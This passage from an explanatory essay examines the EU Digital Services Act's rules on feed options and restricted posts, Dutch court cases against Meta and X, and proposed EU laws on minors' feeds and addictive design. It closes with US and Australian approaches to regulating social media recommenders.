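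A mixed design leaves open where to set the minimum. If the minimum covers everything that offends a large group, individuals have little left to decide. If it covers only explicit threats, a campaign of hundreds of mild insults could continue. Public opinion gives some guidance on extreme cases, but a single worldwide minimum will seem too strict to some Americans and too weak to many people in France or Brazil.

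A platform can also set a minimum standard but fail to act on reports. Heung and colleagues describe creators who had to delete abusive comments themselves after the platform failed to act on reports. To find out whether a mixed design protects targets, a platform could follow people for several weeks after they report harassment and measure how many threads remain visible to anyone, how often the harassers return and how much time the targets spend on filters. If it counted only the abuse in the targets' own feeds, it would appear successful even if it hid all the abuse from them and removed none of it.

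## Legal duties on feed options and restricted posts

Companies mostly decide for themselves how strictly to moderate lawful content and which controls to offer, but some laws limit their discretion. The most detailed is the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022). It requires platforms to give an author an explanation when they remove or demote a particular post. Platforms must also give readers a general description of how the feed works, and the largest platforms must offer a version that doesn't use profiling, which is automated analysis of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

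### What the Digital Services Act requires

| Article | Who must comply | What it requires | What it doesn't require |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | All services that host users' content | Reasons for the author when the service restricts content as illegal or against its terms | Reasons for ordinary ranking, or any notice to readers |
| 27 | Online platforms, except those run by small companies | A description of the main ranking parameters, and easy access to any feed options | Any options at all |
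| 38 | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | At least one option for each recommender that doesn't use profiling | Making that option the default |

If the platform halves the score of the doubtful health claim in the hypothetical feed because the post breaks a rule on medical misinformation, the author should get a statement under Article 17. The statement should name the rule, give the facts behind the decision and the restriction's duration, and explain how to appeal. If the score falls because the system predicts fewer likes, the author gets no statement, since the platform hasn't found anything wrong with the post. It is less clear whether the author should get one when the platform demotes "borderline" content, because the duty depends on whether the post conflicts with the platform's terms.

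Article 27 requires less detail. A platform must explain which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why, but it doesn't have to publish their weights. For example, it could describe predicted replies the same way whether their weight was 13.5 or 5. It must also describe any options people have for influencing the ranking. If it offers several, people must be able to switch between them directly from the part of the site where the feed appears.

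Only Article 38 requires platforms to create a feed option. Verfassungsblog (2023) describes it as a duty to offer at least one version of the recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. That version could be chronological or ranked by everyone's likes.

A platform could comply with all three articles without offering a "show less" button, or while offering one that changes almost nothing. It also wouldn't have to tell people how long the button's effect lasts, a disclosure Trattner proposes. Article 25, which forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, is probably a better legal basis for challenging a useless button. A "Don't recommend channel" button that did nothing might well be deceptive. It would be harder to argue that about a button that removed about three-quarters of a channel's videos, as YouTube's did in Mozilla's test.

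It makes sense to give authors more explanation than readers, because authors can lose an audience or income when a post is restricted, while readers don't need a formal statement each time they reject a video. But readers shouldn't have to guess what the button for rejecting videos does, since a platform could explain it once for everybody.

### Bits of Freedom's case against Meta

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over the rules on feed options. Facebook and Instagram already had feeds that didn't use profiling, but Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that Meta hid them behind a logo. People who chose one also lost direct access to features such as private messages. When they reopened the app, Meta put them back in the profiled feed.

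On 2 October 2025, the Amsterdam District Court ruled against Meta. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the court found that the setting for a feed without profiling was not directly and easily accessible in several places, including Facebook's homepage and the Reels sections of both services. CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* reports that the court also treated the automatic return to the profiled feed as a "dark pattern", a manipulative design that the DSA prohibits. Meta had to keep a person's choice until that person changed it.

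In the second part of the ruling, the court required feed choices to be persistent, meaning that reopening the app can't cancel a user's explicit instruction. Without this requirement, someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have to choose the feed 3,650 times a year. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri (2026) links the ruling to "choice fatigue", in which platforms wear people down by making them repeat a choice.

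Meta said it fundamentally disagreed with the ruling and would appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pays-Bas*. It lost the appeal on 11 March 2026, according to EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026). Digital Watch's *Dutch court increases pressure on Meta over non-profiling social media feeds* reports that the appeal court also doubled the maximum penalty for non-compliance, from €5 million to €10 million. Meta's revenue in 2024 averaged nearly $19 million an hour, so the penalty alone gives it little reason to comply.

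The rulings came from summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, and cover only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri thinks they may still influence how the rest of the EU interprets the law. Jahangir (2025), in *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement*, contrasts the lawsuit with the European Commission's more cautious approach and argues that private cases can make the DSA tangible for users. But such cases depend on somebody having the time and money to sue.

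The case was also unusually easy to prove, because anybody could choose the feed, close and reopen the app, and see that the choice was gone. Proving that a "not interested" button has stopped working would take something closer to Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on TikTok. The court didn't have to decide how much effect such a button should have.

### Mekić's case against X

Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic, won a case about the visibility of his account on X. In 2023 he wrote a newspaper article criticising a proposed EU law against child abuse, which he thought would allow mass surveillance. After he posted about it on X, other users told him they couldn't find his account (Leiden University, 2025).

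X at first replied only in general terms that its automated systems might have triggered a temporary restriction. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X told Mekić in January 2024 that it had wrongly associated his post with child sexual exploitation. The English translation of the judgment from Columbia Global Freedom of Expression (2024) records that X had reviewed the post, found no violation and lifted the restriction.

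In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court rejected X's argument that Article 17 of the DSA didn't apply because X had restricted a user's whole account rather than one post. If the court had accepted this argument, a platform could have avoided giving reasons by hiding everything an author posted instead of one item. Leerssen (2024), in *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, calls the decision the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17, to his knowledge, and the first award of damages under the DSA.

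In a separate case, a court ordered X to give Mekić access to information about how it had processed his personal data or face a €4,000 penalty. Leiden University reports that the two sides were back in court over this in 2025. Article 17 should let most authors learn of a restriction without having to discover it themselves and sue.

Mekić's experience supports the duty to give reasons, because other users noticed the restriction before he did and the accusation against him turned out to be wrong. X, however, says it notified him several times. Techdirt objects that the same duty makes sites explain themselves to trolls and could effectively outlaw restricting malicious users without their knowledge.

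Techdirt's argument is reasonable for people who are determined to evade penalties, because a harasser who learns that nobody can see an account will probably open another. Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive, high-volume commercial content, which covers much spam but not a personal campaign against somebody. Still, most people who break a rule aren't running a campaign. When Facebook deleted content and told the people who had posted it, they broke fewer rules later, but silently hiding comments had no significant effect. A narrow exception for repeated evasion would therefore be better than a general right to restrict people secretly.

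### Commission proceedings and audits

The DSA also requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those their recommender systems create. The Commission can act against a harmful feed under these rules even if the platform offers every option Articles 27 and 38 require.

In early 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the recommender itself, according to Galissaire (2026) in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*. The Commission was concerned that these features put people into "autopilot mode" and may lead to compulsive use, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. Galissaire also lists a preliminary finding from April 2026 that Meta had failed to deal adequately with the risks of under-13s using Facebook and Instagram,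 and proceedings against Snapchat over the protection of minors.

The Commission's finding on TikTok is preliminary, and the company can respond before a final decision. But the case addresses a problem that a right to choose can't solve, because someone scrolling without thinking is unlikely to stop and look for the settings.

Very large platforms must also pay for independent audits every year. According to the law firm Freshfields, auditors assess whether a platform's measures against the risks it has identified are adequate and effective. Whether they test a "not interested" button could therefore depend on how the platform describes it. An auditor has a reason to measure how much harmful content TikTok's button removes if TikTok presents it as a protection against that content, but may check little more than whether the terms mention the button if it is presented only as a convenience.

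Regulators can get more information than an outside researcher using automated accounts. The Commission can ask a platform to explain how it designed and tested its recommender, and can order access to its algorithms and databases. It could, for example, ask for an experiment like Meta's on Instagram, which would directly estimate a control's effect.

### Stronger recommendations for minors

The EU comes closest to asking for an effective "show less" button in its guidance on children. In guidelines that explain the DSA's general duty to protect minors, the European Commission (2025) recommends that feedback have a "swift, direct and lasting impact" on recommendations. If a minor reports or hides content, the platform should permanently remove it from that minor's recommendations and show less content like it. Minors should also be able to reset their feeds "completely and permanently".

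A reset alone can't be permanent if the system keeps learning from what the teenager watches. The guidelines partly address this. They recommend that platforms prioritise "explicit" signals, such as chosen topics, survey answers and "show me less" buttons, over "implicit" ones, such as clicks and time spent. Platforms should use implicit signals only after assessing whether this is in the minor's best interests.

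The Knight-Georgetown Institute says this is the first regulatory framework to make that distinction. The definitions leave some room for dispute. A platform could call a like explicit because it is a deliberate action, but likes are also among the engagement signals that recommenders have used for years.

The guidelines also say that platforms should explain why they recommended each item, invite minors to choose subjects when they sign up and regularly afterwards, and consider making a feed without profiling the default. The Commission cites the experiments by Milli and colleagues and by Piccardi and colleagues, among others, as evidence that recommenders can amplify harmful material. The participants in both experiments were adults in the United States, so the results are weak evidence about what would help a 15-year-old.

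Dreyer points out in *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* that the guidelines aren't legally binding. The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* of 17 September 2026 would turn parts of them into law. Its rules for recommenders, which Rijo (2026) describes in *EU KIDS Act sets 6-month deadline to disable existing under-15 accounts*, are stricter than the guidelines.

| | 2025 guidelines | Proposed KIDS Act |
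|---|---|---|
| Stated preferences | Prioritise them | Give them "priority and primary weight" |
| Watching, clicking and similar behaviour | Use only after assessing the minor's interests | Off by default |
| Data from outside the service | Don't use behavioural data | Don't use personal data |
| Legal force | None of their own | Binding if Parliament and the Council agree |

The term "primary weight" may be imprecise. A platform using the earlier formula, which mixed predicted engagement with predicted stated value, might comply by giving stated value 60% of the weight. Suppose a prank video scores 0.9 for engagement and 0.45 for stated value, and a science video scores 0.4 and 0.55. The prank video still ranks higher, by 0.63 to 0.49, because the engagement scores differ much more than the stated-value scores. A regulator would have to check which videos rank highest, as well as which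 weight is larger.

The default matters more. If the platform turns off implicit signals, the prank loses most of its advantage, and the weighting becomes a problem mainly for minors who turn those signals back on. But the system has little information about a teenager who hasn't chosen any topics, and it may show them whatever is popular. Inviting users to choose topics is therefore an important part of the design.

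The proposal could also change many adults' feeds. Galissaire explains that its design rules would apply unless a provider had used an age check to establish that the user was over 18. Adults who declined the check would get the protections meant for minors. Some might prefer that feed, but those who wanted the ordinary one would have to give up some privacy.

Most coverage has focused on a different part of the proposal, which would stop children under 15 from opening their own social media accounts. Those aged 13 and 14 could use limited, parent-controlled accounts for up to an hour a day. The proposal is not yet law, and the Commission is still gathering feedback on it.

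### An off switch in the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the Digital Fairness Act, which would cover adults too. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) note that the Act would count continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision". Consumer law could then deal more easily with feeds, where people spend time rather than money.

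The proposal would ban manipulative interfaces on any business's website or app and blacklist ten practices. One is repeatedly urging people to reverse a decision, which might cover an app that kept asking someone to return to the profiled feed. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the wider ban would close a gap in the DSA, whose own ban applies only to online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already covers. The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, which would deter Meta far more than a €10 million fine.

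The main remedy for addictive features is to let users turn them off, as Stanciuc (2026) also reports in *Digital Fairness Act*. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for daily use and some interactions with AI among these features. Turning off autoplay or endless scrolling would change how easily people can stop looking at posts, but wouldn't in itself change which posts a recommender picks.

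Domínguez de Olazábal, of the campaign group European Digital Rights, objects that this leaves people to protect themselves from features that companies designed to hold their attention. The Commission had considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models and people's experience. Domínguez de Olazábal compares the result to cookie banners, where companies made refusal so tedious that people blamed the law.

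The objection about defaults is convincing because few people in Meta's test hid like counts unless hiding was the default. In the Commission's consultation, 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design wanted people to have to opt in. That figure is weaker evidence because it leaves out everyone who opposed EU action, and people who answer such consultations aren't typical of the public.

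A default-off rule would also have drawbacks. Many people like autoplay for music or a television series, and would have to turn it back on. But they would notice that it was missing, whereas someone who watches for longer than they meant to because of autoplay may never learn that they can turn it off.

Parliament and the Council hadn't taken positions on the proposal when the Commission published it. The rules would apply 12 months after the law entered into force, so they probably won't bind any platform before 2028.

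### The United States and Australia

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what lawmakers can require of feeds. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms could remove or down-rank posts. Both laws also required platforms to explain individual decisions, somewhat as Article 17 does. The Court sent the cases back to lower courts without a final ruling, but the majority said a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content standards.

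The majority did not decide whether a feed that responds only to users' behaviour is protected. A platform's decision to demote posts promoting a false cancer cure may therefore have stronger protection than its decision to rank videos by predicted watch time. Real feeds, including X's, combine both kinds of ranking, so a court would have trouble classifying them.

Some states have focused on minors instead. New York and California both passed laws in 2024 that restrict "addictive feeds" for under-18s unless a parent consents. Both laws still let minors see posts from accounts they have chosen to follow. In September 2025 a federal appeals court refused to block most of California's law, partly because it thought that whether a personalised feed counts as expression depends on how the feed works.

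These laws give the main decision to parents, while the EU's proposal would let teenagers shape a personalised feed by saying what they want. The EU's approach seems better for older teenagers, if the controls work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Youth Personalization Report* (2026) notes that personalisation can help young people find relevant resources but can also steer them towards harmful content. A chronological feed removes both kinds of recommendation.

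An Australian parliamentary committee recommended in November 2024 that people be able to alter, reset or turn off the algorithms behind their feeds. The objection to the EU's off switch applies here too, and turning off the algorithm wouldn't remove accounts it had led people to follow. An off switch is easy to define in law and to audit. A right to alter the algorithm would be more useful to people who like most of their recommendations, but it would need a standard for how much a request has to change the feed.
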